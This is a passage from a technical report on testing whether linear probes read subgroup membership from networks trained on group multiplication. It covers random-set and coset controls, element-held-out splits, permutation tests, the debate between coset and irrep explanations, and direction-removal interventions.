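It is also worth probing sets built from the cosets of a different subgroup. In C100, the numbers with remainder 0 or 1 modulo 4 form a set of 50, made of two cosets of the multiples of 4. Its indicator is

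1/2 + 1/2 cos(πg/2) + 1/2 sin(πg/2),

which uses only frequency 25. The table compares this set with the even numbers (own working).

| Frequencies in the activations | Best accuracy on even numbers | Best accuracy on remainder 0 or 1 modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 only | 100% | 50% |
| 25 only | 75% | 100% |
| 25 and 50 | 100% | 100% |

If probes for both sets score 100%, the layer contains the full remainder modulo 4, and the even numbers are just one of the sets that a probe can read from it. Testing a random set would not show this, because a probe for it would score poorly in all three cases.

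Some unions of cosets are harder to separate, though. One example consists of the even permutations in S5 that send a chosen object to position 1 or 2, together with the odd ones that send it to position 3, 4 or 5. These 60 permutations form five cosets of a subgroup of order 12. A probe with access only to the sign and standard irreps can't separate them from the rest of S5, because being even would have to raise the score for some positions and lower it for others (own working). Coset controls should therefore include several unions, and a control built from the irreps that the network has learned would be even stricter.

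The table sets out what each control should show if the explanation it tests is correct.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is true |
|---|---|---|
| The input encoding identifies the elements | Probe random sets of the same size | H and R score equally well |
| The activations have spare dimensions | Count the directions they occupy, and probe random sets | There are about as many directions as elements, and the probe fits any set |
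| The probe memorises elements | Fit it to fewer pairs or with stronger weight decay | The scores on H and R fall together |
| The probe memorises pairs | Shuffle the labels by pair, and score held-out pairs | The probe fits both real and shuffled labels, but both score at chance on new pairs |
| The probe reads only the product | Shuffle pair labels among pairs with the same product | Real and shuffled labels score the same |
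| The architecture or the procedure creates the gap | Repeat the test on untrained networks | The gap is already there before training |
| Training on any table creates the gap | Train on a table of random answers | The same gap appears |
| The network divides the group into cosets without singling out H | Probe the other cosets of H | Every coset scores as well as H |
| The network represents a different or finer partition | Probe unions of another subgroup's cosets | Some unions score at least as well as H |

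## Holding out elements and repeating over runs

The random-set control can reveal that a probe has memorised which elements belong to H. A better choice of test data prevents this memorisation from raising the probe's score. The usual precaution of scoring a probe on pairs not used to fit it does little for groups, because both elements of a new pair have usually appeared in the fitting data.

### Splitting by pair and splitting by element

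Each element of S5 occurs in 239 of the 14,400 pairs. If a researcher fits the probe on a random 80% of the pairs, each element appears in about 191 of them (own arithmetic). That is plenty for the probe to memorize which elements belong to the set, whether the set is A5 or a random one, and to apply this to the remaining pairs.

In the stricter method, the researcher holds out some elements, fits the probe on pairs of the others, and tests it on pairs made only of held-out elements. The table shows what happens in S5 when a probe on the one-hot input predicts the pair label for any set of 60 elements, with 24 elements held out, half of them in the set (own working).

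| Test pairs | Number of pairs available | AUC of a probe that only looks up elements |
|---|---|---|
| Both elements also occur in the fitting pairs | 9,216, shared between fitting and testing | 100% |
| One element is held out | 4,608 | 83% |
| Both elements are held out | 576 | 50% |

The middle row shows why both elements are held out. When only one is, a probe that has learned nothing about it can still correctly predict "no" whenever the familiar element lies outside the set.

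Biologists who predict interactions between proteins use the same three classes, which *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* credits to Park and Marcotte. According to *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks*, Park and Marcotte found that models scored significantly better when the members of the test pairs also appeared in the training data. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* reports low scores on pairs of unfamiliar drugs, but describes these scores as realistic for drugs with few known interactions.

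The element split applies only to the probe. The network trains on most of the multiplication table, including products involving all 120 permutations, and the researcher withholds only the subgroup labels of 24 permutations from the probe's training. If the network's training also left out those 24, their input weights would stay random, and the probe could not test what the network had learned about them.

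With this split, the labels used for fitting carry no information about which held-out elements belong to a random set R, since every choice of 12 elements from the 24 is equally likely. If the probe predicts whether a lies in R, its AUC therefore averages exactly 50% over random sets, whatever the activations contain (own derivation). Untrained networks should also average 50%, for H as well as R, instead of the near-perfect scores that a pair split allows.

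A probe can still identify held-out members of a subgroup if all the members share a direction. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, the hidden units for the sign respond the same way to all even permutations. A probe that learns this direction from 96 permutations can use it to classify the other 24.

A low score on held-out elements is harder to interpret than a high one. In a layer with 1,000 units, 96 elements may not be enough to locate a weak direction, so the probe can miss a subgroup that is linearly separable. If refitting with fewer elements held out raises the score, the original probe probably had too few training examples.

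The element split doesn't remove the leak from closure, so the researcher still needs separate labels for a and b. For the product label, the researcher should hold out products, because a probe on a late layer may memorise the coset of each of the 120 possible answers. The probe should be fitted on pairs whose product is one of 96 elements and tested on the 2,880 pairs that give the other 24 (own working).

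### What recent probing papers held out

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* includes probes that predict statistics of short word sequences, such as how often one token follows another. No sequence occurs in both the fitting and the test data, and the control task gives each sequence a random value. The control probes had a negative R² throughout the network's training, which means they did worse than guessing the average. In the paper's tasks on grammar and word meaning, the control task labels words instead, and the same words occur in both sets, so the control probes could memorise the labels.

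The test sequences in the first group were new, but both tokens in each two-token sequence had appeared in the fitting data. This was not a problem because the random values were assigned to whole sequences. The fitting and test data must not share the items that control labels are assigned to. In a subgroup probe those items are single elements, so holding out whole pairs is not enough.

In another experiment in the same paper, a probe predicted from the beginning of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. No sentence beginning occurred in both halves of the split. A rule based only on the last token before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer. The probe reached 93%, so even with this strict-looking split, one familiar token could provide most of its advantage over that baseline.

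*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* splits its data by question, because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. The real probes had mean AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80 in the two language models. A control that gave each position a random label still scored 0.62 and 0.60, because the held-out questions have the same positions as the training questions. A second control, which shuffled labels within each position, came closer to chance, at 0.55 and 0.53.

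### How much 576 test pairs are worth

Holding out 24 elements gives 576 test pairs, but they are far from independent. If the probe predicts whether a is even and its score depends only on a, each held-out permutation gets the same prediction in all 24 pairs where it appears as a. Misclassifying one permutation therefore lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.

Treating the 576 pairs as independent makes the error bars much too small. With 12 even and 12 odd permutations, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 12 points, but assuming independence gives 2.4 points (own arithmetic from the standard formula). An AUC of 65% would then appear to be more than six standard deviations above chance, when it is only about 1.2 above.

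Political scientists face the same problem with pairs of countries, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) derives standard errors that allow for shared members. In its simulations, methods that ignored the sharing grossly understated the uncertainty, while the new method was quite reliable with at least about 50 to 100 units, which is more than the 24 elements here.

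A researcher can use all 120 permutations by dividing them into five folds of 24 and holding out each fold in turn. If the folds were independent, the standard deviation of the average AUC for a useless probe would fall to about 5 points. But the elements tested in one fold help to fit the probes for the other four, so chance similarities between elements count twice. For a simple linear classifier that compares each element's average similarity to members and non-members, this makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large (own working). The formula of Aronow and colleagues doesn't apply here because it concerns the coefficients of a single regression. Running many random sets through the same procedure is an easier way to measure the standard deviation directly.

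### A p-value from random sets

For one network, the researcher draws many random sets of |H| elements, fits a probe to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random sets that score at least as well as H) / (1 + number of random sets drawn).

Adding 1 counts H itself among the sets. If the network treated H like any other set of its size, H would be equally likely to have any rank, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random set, 0.05 with 19, and 0.001 with 999.

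Labels have to be shuffled among independent units. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same reasoning type. The 600 combinations of source and target tasks came from only 25 tasks, so the paper shuffled the types among the tasks rather than among the combinations. None of 100,000 shuffles matched the observed difference, which gives p = 1/100,001. Drawing random sets of elements instead of shuffling labels across pairs follows the same principle.

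H and the random sets must also be treated identically. The same paper chose each real probe's regularization strength by cross-validation within the fitting data, which is good practice, but reused that setting for the control probes. In a permutation test, it is safer to tune the regularization separately for each random set, because otherwise only H has a probe tuned to it.

The p-value applies to one subgroup in one layer. S5 has 154 proper, non-trivial subgroups, which fall into 17 types if we ignore the names of the objects (standard count). Testing one of each type at the 5% level would give a 58% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent (own arithmetic). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold then becomes 0.05/17, or about 0.003, and a p-value that low requires at least 339 random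 sets. If a researcher probes all five subgroups that fix one object and reports the best result, that counts as five tests.

A less severe correction is possible for the choice of layer. The researcher compares the best score of H over all layers with the best score of each random set over all layers, so that H and the random sets have the same number of chances to score high by luck. This works less well across subgroups of different order, because their scores have different spreads. With D5, for example, each fold would contain only two members, and the AUC of a useless probe on one fold would have a standard deviation of 22 points (own arithmetic).

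### Random sets and training runs answer different questions

Comparing A5 with a thousand random sets can show that one network separates A5 unusually well, but estimating how often training produces such a network requires independently trained networks. Kvinge and colleagues trained three for each of their plots of probe scores. Even if all three had shown a clear gap, the 95% interval for the share of networks that show a clear gap would run from 29% to 100% (own arithmetic, exact binomial interval).

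The two kinds of repetition are easy to confuse. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* fits its probes with three random seeds but uses a single training run of each language model, so the variation across seeds measures the stability of the probes. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* repeats each experiment ten times, changing both the seed and the data split each time, so its standard deviations combine variation from training with variation from the choice of test data. For a subgroup study, it is better to keep the element folds fixed across networks and vary them separately within each network.

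*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the irreps a network uses change with the random seed, so variation between runs is also part of the result. If the probe fails on A5 in an accurate network, that run is still a valid result and should stay in the count. Researchers should not keep training new networks until one shows the gap.

If some networks separate A5 almost perfectly and the rest not at all, the mean describes neither group. The main result should therefore be the number of networks that pass the permutation test, next to a plot with one point per network. With 20 networks and a 5% threshold, one network is expected to pass by chance, and four or more would pass by chance in fewer than 2% of experiments (own arithmetic).

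Explaining the variation also takes many runs. Kvinge and colleagues noticed a link between slow convergence and a detectable A5. Suppose this link rested on six networks, three slow ones with a detectable A5 and three fast ones without. If speed were unrelated to A5, this split would still occur by chance 1 time in 20 (own arithmetic). Because they noticed the trend after looking at the results, confirming it would require newly trained networks.

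### A worked protocol for S5

The following plan tests for A5 in transformers trained on S5. The number of networks and the thresholds are suggestions.

1. Before training, fix the subgroup (A5), the label (whether a is even), the layer (the equals sign after the second attention layer) and the score (AUC). A later change of any of these counts as another test.
2. Train 20 networks that differ only in their random seeds. Decide in advance what test accuracy a network must reach, such as 99%, and report how many fall short.
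3. Divide the 120 permutations into five folds, each with 12 even and 12 odd permutations. Use the same folds for every network.
4. For each fold, fit the probe on the 9,216 pairs made from the other 96 permutations, and choose the regularization by a further split of those 96. Score the fold's 576 pairs, average the 24 scores for each a, and calculate the AUC from the 24 averages. Then average the AUC over the five folds.
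5. Draw 999 random sets with 12 members in each fold, and repeat step 4 for each set. Calculate the p-value, and the gap between the AUC for A5 and the mean AUC for the random sets.
6. Count the networks with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and give an exact binomial interval for their share.

For each choice of regularization, the plan involves 100,000 probes. If the probes use least squares, the step that takes the most computation is factorising a matrix of activations. All 1,000 sets share the same activations, so this step happens only once per fold and network, or 100 times in all (own arithmetic).

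In this invented example, all 20 networks reach 99% accuracy. In 14 of them, the AUC for A5 is about 98% and no random set matches it, so p = 0.001. In the other six, the AUC is about 52% and the p-values are above 0.2. The mean AUC would be 84%, which is not close to the AUC of any network. The researcher should report that in 14 of 20 networks, a linear probe could read the parity of a for permutations it had not been fitted on. The estimated proportion for S5 transformers trained with these settings is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%.

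## What a successful probe says about the network's algorithm

A probe that passes these tests shows that a linear classifier can read subgroup membership from a network's activations, but not how the network multiplies. Researchers have proposed two algorithms, either of which would make subgroups readable. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network multiplies irrep matrices, so a probe can read subgroups whose irreps the network has kept. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* argues instead that the network finds the cosets that contain the product and picks the one element they share.

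For A5 the two accounts coincide, because multiplying the signs of a and b is both multiplying one-by-one matrices and combining two cosets. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports that every network has at least two hidden units for the sign, and accepts that the networks multiply this one irrep. The two accounts also coincide for any other subgroup of index 2. Four of the five subgroups that Kvinge and colleagues name have index 2, so their results can't favour either account.

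### How cosets can identify a product in S5

A5 is the only proper, non-trivial normal subgroup of S5, and knowing which of its cosets contains the product only narrows the product from 120 permutations to 60. In the coset account, the network narrows it further using cosets of conjugate subgroups, such as the five subgroups that each fix one object.

Suppose a network has to determine whether the permutation ab moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Since b acts first, this happens when b moves the object to some position m and a moves it from m to position 1. So the network needs to compute where b sends position 5 and which position a sends to position 1, and check whether the two match. The first position depends only on b's left coset of the subgroup that fixes 5, and the second depends only on a's right coset of the subgroup that fixes 1.

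A single hidden unit can compare the two by adding numbers. The table's values come from the paper's example, rewritten for the order of multiplication used here.

| Position m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if a sends m to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Added if b sends 5 to m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers sum to zero exactly when the positions match, that is, when ab sends 5 to 1. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. Of the 25 combinations, 5 give zero, 10 give a positive sum and 10 a negative one (own count). If the unit is active, ab therefore does not send 5 to 1, but if it is inactive, there is a one-in-three chance that ab does. A partner unit with all signs reversed is active for the other ten combinations, so ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when both units are inactive.

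The network finds the product by elimination. When either unit is active, its output weights lower the scores of the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1, relative to all others. There are 25 such sets, one for each choice of starting and final position, and every permutation belongs to five of them. The correct product keeps its full score because the units for its five sets are all inactive. Any wrong answer sends at least two objects to the wrong place, so active units lower its score at least twice (own working).

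In such a network, a linear probe could easily be trained to predict whether the product ab lies in the subgroup that fixes object 5. The two units that check whether ab sends 5 to 5 are both zero when ab is in the subgroup, and one of them is active otherwise (own deduction).

### Units that follow the cosets of F20

The researchers first noticed this pattern with a less obvious subgroup. They plotted how much each of the 120 permutations, as the first element a, contributed to one hidden unit's sum before the ReLU. The contributions formed a few tight clusters, and the permutations in each cluster made up a coset of F20, the subgroup of order 20 that a probe can't separate using only the sign and standard irreps.

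The elimination procedure also works for F20, with cosets in place of positions. Multiplying by a permutation in S5 rearranges the six left cosets of F20. A unit can assign a number to each coset and check whether ab moves one chosen coset to another. This gives 36 sets of 20 permutations. Two different permutations in S5 move at most two of the six cosets to the same places, so every wrong answer loses points at least four times (own working from a standard result).

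To find such units automatically, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* defines the coset concentration of a function f on G as

C_H(f) = (sum over the cosets of H of the variance of f within the coset) / (variance of f over G).

A function that is constant on each coset scores 0. The score is the index k if the cosets explain none of the variance, because the numerator is a sum rather than an average. In general, the score is k(1 − s), where s is the share of the variance that the coset averages explain (own derivation). The F20 unit scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, so the six cosets already explained about half of the variance. By step 130,000, its score was below 0.00001.

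The researchers trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, each with one hidden layer and 40% of the multiplication table. They searched all subgroups for the one with the lowest score for each hidden unit. More than 99.2% of units scored below 1, and most of these below one millionth. Even the threshold of 1 is fairly strict, since at index 6 the cosets must explain more than five-sixths of the variance. A function with random values on S5 would score about 2 on average for A5, and more for any other proper, non-trivial subgroup (own working).

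Every network had some units that followed the subgroups fixing one object. Many networks also used other subgroups, sometimes with only one or two units each. Removing all units that scored 1 or more did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, but this is a weak test because it removes only about one unit per network on average (own arithmetic). The scores are much stronger evidence that individual units follow cosets.

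### Evidence that fits both accounts

Chughtai and colleagues supported the irrep account partly by showing that a network's score for a possible answer c correlates with the character of abc⁻¹. Counting cosets produces the same correlation. For the subgroups that fix one object, the number of cosets containing both ab and c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. This number equals 1 plus the character of the standard irrep at abc⁻¹ (own working). It is 5 when c is the correct product and at most 3 otherwise.

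*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* also reports evidence that it describes as hard to reconcile with matrix multiplication. The output weights of units that follow the same coset have a mean correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for units that only follow conjugate subgroups. Some units follow cosets of D5 using one five-dimensional irrep in some runs and the other in different runs. These units behave identically, but under the irrep account they would be two different mechanisms.

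The researchers also changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if units work by cancellation. For example, reversing the sign of both inputs to a unit should do no harm, but reversing only one should be disastrous. The results matched these predictions. However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the changes on networks trained on C53, a group of prime order.

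| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on C53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of a's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

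Every intervention affected C53 in the same direction as S5, even though C53 has no proper, non-trivial subgroups whose cosets a network could use. The results therefore do little to confirm the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

For prime groups, someone could defend a looser version of the account, in which units follow sets that resemble cosets. This version is hard to distinguish from the claim that the network uses frequencies, because any wave on a cyclic group produces such near-cosets. In C101, for instance, adding 5 at frequency 20 takes an element 100/101 of the way round the circle, so the 15 numbers from −35 to 35 in steps of 5 all have a cosine above 0.9. In C100, the multiples of 5 all have a cosine of 1 at the same frequency (own example).

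### One description that combines cosets and irreps

Wu and colleagues explain why the same units can look like evidence for both accounts. The standard irrep of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space. This space contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each of the five objects that S5 permutes. They are the four-dimensional counterpart of the corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation's matrix rearranges these vectors just as the permutation rearranges the objects. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of an irrep ρ permute the vectors among themselves in this way.

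Each hidden unit measures how far the vectors extend along one direction, giving five numbers like those in the table above. The unit is constant on cosets because there are only five vectors, and it stays within one irrep's block because the measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g).

This also explains why the five numbers add up to zero, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do, because the five vectors add up to zero. The numbers 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 (own example) would cancel just as well against their negatives, but they include a constant of 1, their average, which belongs to the trivial irrep. The coset account alone doesn't explain why networks should avoid that constant.

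Wu and colleagues proved that a function comes from a ρ-set in this way exactly when it lies in a single irrep's block and is constant on the cosets of a non-trivial subgroup. Neither condition is enough alone. The character of the standard irrep lies in one block, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on such cosets. The indicator of D5 is constant on cosets but needs several irreps. All 100 S5 networks they examined met both conditions. Both earlier papers were therefore right about single units, and the dispute is about how the units work together.

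In the proposed algorithm, the network has one unit, or group of units, for each ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set, and all these units measure along the same direction. The standard irrep therefore needs at least 5² = 25 units. The five-dimensional irrep for F20 needs at least 36, and the product of the standard and sign irreps needs at least 100 because its smallest ρ-set has ten vectors. By my calculation, the six-dimensional irrep would need 400, far more than the 128 units in these networks, which may be why Chughtai and colleagues never saw a network learn it. The number of vectors also explains why networks learn the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign irrep, although both have dimension 4.

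Wu and colleagues tested how complete each explanation is by using it to produce a guarantee of the network's accuracy that a computer can check. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the idealised network's lead for the correct answer is larger than this difference, the real network must also answer correctly. A good explanation should let the program guarantee high accuracy faster than checking every pair.

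The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, and took 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. Its guarantee was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where it failed visibly departed from the proposed algorithm. In some, the units measured along different directions, and in others some pairs of vectors had no unit.

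Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to choose how to translate an informal explanation into a program. The ρ-set explanation is still the best supported of the three, but it explains only about half of the networks, which are all small and have one hidden layer. Finding F20 with a probe in a much deeper transformer doesn't show that the transformer uses the same algorithm.

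### A probe test against the network's own irreps

In *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, Brook Stefanou tried to distinguish between the coset and irrep accounts with a probe, then posted a larger version of the experiment on a forum in June 2026. The results deserve some caution because this was Stefanou's first project in the field, though the number of networks is unusually large.

The experiment compares two groups of order 104, the dihedral group D52 and the dicyclic group. D52 has 52 rotations and 52 reflections. The dicyclic group also contains a cyclic subgroup of order 52, but each of its other 52 elements squares to the half-turn instead of the identity. Both groups have four irreps of dimension 1 and 25 of dimension 2. They also have the same character table, which lists the characters of all the irreps, so evidence based only on characters can't distinguish them. If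 networks treat the two groups differently, the cause must be some structure that the character table doesn't capture, and this is where the two accounts might disagree.

Stefanou trained one-layer transformers on both groups and fitted linear probes to the activations at the final position, where the network predicts the product ab. The probes used product labels, so they predicted which coset of a subgroup contained ab. Stefanou fitted probes for all seven proper, non-trivial normal subgroups of each group, with indices from 2 to 52 (own working).

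Each probe had two controls. The random-partition control extends the random-set control to several cosets by dividing the group at random into sets of the same size. The other is a reference classifier that uses only the matrix entries of irreps the network kept, since a reference with all the irreps would always succeed. Stefanou counted an irrep as kept if its share of the embedding weights was more than twice what random weights would give. About four or five of the 29 blocks usually met this threshold, and together they held about 80% of the total squared weight.

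The main result is the excess, the probe's accuracy minus the reference's. In the first version, with 27 random seeds for which both groups' networks had generalised, the mean excess was −0.055 for the dihedral group and −0.044 for the dicyclic group. In the larger version, with 105 such seeds, the mean excess was again at or below zero for both groups. The probes often reached 100% accuracy, but only when the reference did too.

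Stefanou also tested fully connected networks because the evidence for the coset account comes from that architecture. With six seeds, the mean excess was +0.05 for the dihedral group and −0.04 for the dicyclic group, and one dihedral subgroup reached +0.55. With 31 seeds, the dihedral mean fell to +0.019, and neither group's mean was distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for the dihedral group barely included zero, so a larger experiment could still find a small positive excess.

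Another result changed more seriously between versions. Stefanou measured how much better full irrep matrices explain the network's output scores than characters alone. With 27 seeds, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.25), and *Irreducible representations versus cosets* calls it "a real null, not an underpowered one". With 105 seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0019) and in the opposite direction to Stefanou's prediction. The coset result has stayed the same so far, but this change is a good reason to wait for an independent replication.

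### Could the excess have counted against cosets?

If the excess is zero, the irreps that the network kept are enough to explain the probes' success. Whether this counts against the coset account is much less clear, because coset functions are sums of irrep entries. A network that worked entirely by cosets would need weights in the corresponding irrep blocks. If those weights were large enough to pass the threshold, the reference would contain the same coset information as the network, and the excess would still be zero (own deduction).

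Stefanou tested the method on artificial activations, and a planted coset signal produced a positive excess. But a signal can do this only if it lies outside the irreps in the reference. In a trained network, a positive excess could mean that the coset information was in a weak irrep below the threshold, or it could come from a ReLU. The earlier example of even numbers and frequency 25 in C100 would give an excess of 25 points, although such a network need not use cosets to multiply (own example). So we can infer little from the sign of the excess about which algorithm the network uses.

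A negative excess is also ambiguous. The reference's inputs are exact matrix entries, while the probe's input is a mixture of signals in only 64 activations. The reference may do better just because its inputs are cleaner, and this advantage could hide a small amount of extra coset information (own deduction).

The choice of subgroups also limits the test. The normal subgroups of the two groups have the same orders, so the coset account doesn't predict a difference between the groups here. But each of the 52 reflections in D52 forms a non-normal subgroup with the identity, and the dicyclic group has no equivalent. The coset account relies on conjugate subgroups of this kind, and Stefanou didn't probe any of them.

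A different measurement on the same networks could be more decisive (own derivation). Let z be the half-turn in the dicyclic group. An accurate network has to distinguish g from zg, and only 13 of the 25 two-dimensional irreps distinguish them. Since z is the only element of order 2, every subgroup of even order contains it, so any function constant on the cosets of such a subgroup has the same value at g and zg. The only other non-trivial subgroup has order 13, and only one of the 13 irreps contains non-zero functions that are constant on that subgroup's cosets.

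If networks multiply by cosets, every accurate network on the dicyclic group should therefore rely on that one irrep to tell g from zg, whereas any of the 13 would work if they multiply irrep matrices. Stefanou measures how much weight each irrep has, and the larger version reports that these 13 tend to form late in training, but not which of them appear. If the other 12 appeared regularly, coset units could not explain how those networks multiply. This would show that the coset account isn't general, though it would not refute it for S5 and S6, the groups for which its proponents claimed it.

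### Finding a subgroup without a candidate

All of these probes require choosing a subgroup first. Kvinge and colleagues admit that they knew what to look for, which is a limitation if the aim is mathematical discovery. Researchers can get a candidate subgroup from the network itself. A simple example is a layer in a C100 network that contains only frequency 20.

If the researcher has a list of all subgroups, coset concentration can replace the probe. It needs only the values of one unit and no training labels. The table gives the score of cos(2πg/5), the cosine at frequency 20, for each proper, non-trivial subgroup of C100 (calculated for this report).

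| Subgroup of C100 | Order | Index | Coset concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 2 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiples of 4 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Multiples of 20 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Multiples of 25 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| Multiples of 50 | 2 | 50 | 0 |

Five subgroups tie at zero, because a function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup of H. The trivial subgroup {0} would score zero for any function. Wu and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the largest subgroup for which the average variance within cosets is below 1% of the total. Here, that subgroup is the multiples of 5.

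The search is practical for S5, which has 156 subgroups, and S6, which has 1,455. But the number grows quickly, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports more than 10 billion for S12. For larger groups, or when nobody has listed the subgroups, a researcher can cluster the activations instead.

At frequency 20, the 100 elements of C100 occupy only five points on the circle, one for each remainder modulo 5. A clustering method such as k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact groups, will find these five sets of 20 without any labels. The researcher then takes the set that contains the identity, 0, and checks whether all 400 sums of two members are also in the set. If they are, the set is a subgroup, because it is finite and closed under addition. Subtracting any one member of another cluster, such as {1, 6, 11, …, 96}, from every element of that cluster gives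 the same subgroup.

A cluster's closure under the group operation is strong evidence because the clustering step never used the multiplication table. C100 has about 10^20 subsets of size 20 that contain 0, and only one of them is a subgroup (my calculation).

Partial closure is much easier to misread. Suppose the clustering makes two mistakes and returns the multiples of 5 with 11 and 16 in place of 10 and 15. Of the 400 sums, 300 (75%) stay in the set. The 20 consecutive numbers from −10 to 9 also score 75%, although they are not close to forming a subgroup.

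A researcher can tell the faulty cluster from the consecutive numbers by adding each member to all 20 members and counting the sums that stay in the set. In the faulty cluster, the count is only 2 for 11 and only 2 for 16, but at least 16 for every other member. The researcher can then remove 11 and 16 and look for the missing elements. For the consecutive numbers, the count falls gradually from 20 for 0 to 10 for −10, so there is no obvious cutoff for removing members (own working).

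Real activations usually contain several frequencies, which can distort the clustering. If a layer contains frequencies 1 and 20, k-means with five clusters could divide the elements by remainder or into five arcs of consecutive numbers. The arcs give more compact clusters once frequency 1 has about 14% more variance than frequency 20 (own working). Separating the irrep blocks first and clustering within each one therefore helps. Wu and colleagues similarly look for ρ-sets by fitting each unit's irrep coefficients, clustering the resulting vectors and checking that every group element moves each cluster centre close to another. Even then, they found clustering the most fragile step and ran it several times for each network.

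If a researcher finds a candidate subgroup by clustering a network's activations, fitting a probe to the same activations adds almost no evidence. The researcher chose the subgroup because the activations separate it, but did not choose the random sets that way, so the p-value from the previous section no longer applies. A fair test probes for the subgroup in other networks, trained with new random seeds and not used in the search.

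## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can read information that the rest of the network barely uses. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, removing the part of the hidden layer that carries sign(ab) hardly changed the loss. Testing for this requires changing the activations and checking whether the network's answers change. Kvinge and colleagues didn't run such a test on their own networks.

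### Why removing the probe's direction fails

The usual test removes the direction that the probe found. If ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and lets the network continue from h′. Researchers often take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needs the information, and a loss near zero as evidence that it doesn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is still in the layer.

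Jiang gives an example in which a layer stores a yes-or-no label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second. The label survives in both cases, so the test can't show whether the network needs it.

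The example depends on a probe that ignores one copy. An ordinary regularized probe would weight two equal copies equally, so removing its direction would delete both. But researchers often rescale the activations to give every coordinate the same spread before fitting, which can cause the same failure. Suppose the second copy is half as strong, so h = (y, y/2). A probe fitted to the rescaled activations weights both copies equally, which corresponds to the direction (1, 2) in the original coordinates. Removing that direction leaves (0.6y, −0.3y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly (own working).

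Jiang tested real networks on three tasks. In the first, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the second, it reads a sequence made from two generators of S3 and reports the running product. In the third, it reads brackets and reports how many are still open. For each task, Jiang used four random seeds to train five kinds of four-layer network: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that updates a running state as it reads), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU.

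After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the changed activations. This refit check showed that the removal had erased almost none of the information the probe reads. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On parity in Mamba, for example, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

Removing one direction had an inconsistent effect on the networks' own answers. It lowered accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by between 0 and 4.9% on parity and S3. An appendix lists much larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, with no explanation for the difference. The size of the losses is therefore less certain than the recovery of the probes.

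### Removing every direction that a probe can use

A better test removes directions until no linear probe works. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as amnesic probing, in which the researcher deletes a property from a network's activations and measures how its behaviour changes. They deleted the property by iterative nullspace projection, a method that Elazar and several co-authors had published in 2020 as a way to remove bias from models. Jiang adds the refit check and a comparison with random directions:

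1. Fit a linear probe for the label to the activations of one layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of removed directions reaches a fixed limit.
5. Remove all of these directions at once inside the running network, and measure its accuracy.
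6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions.

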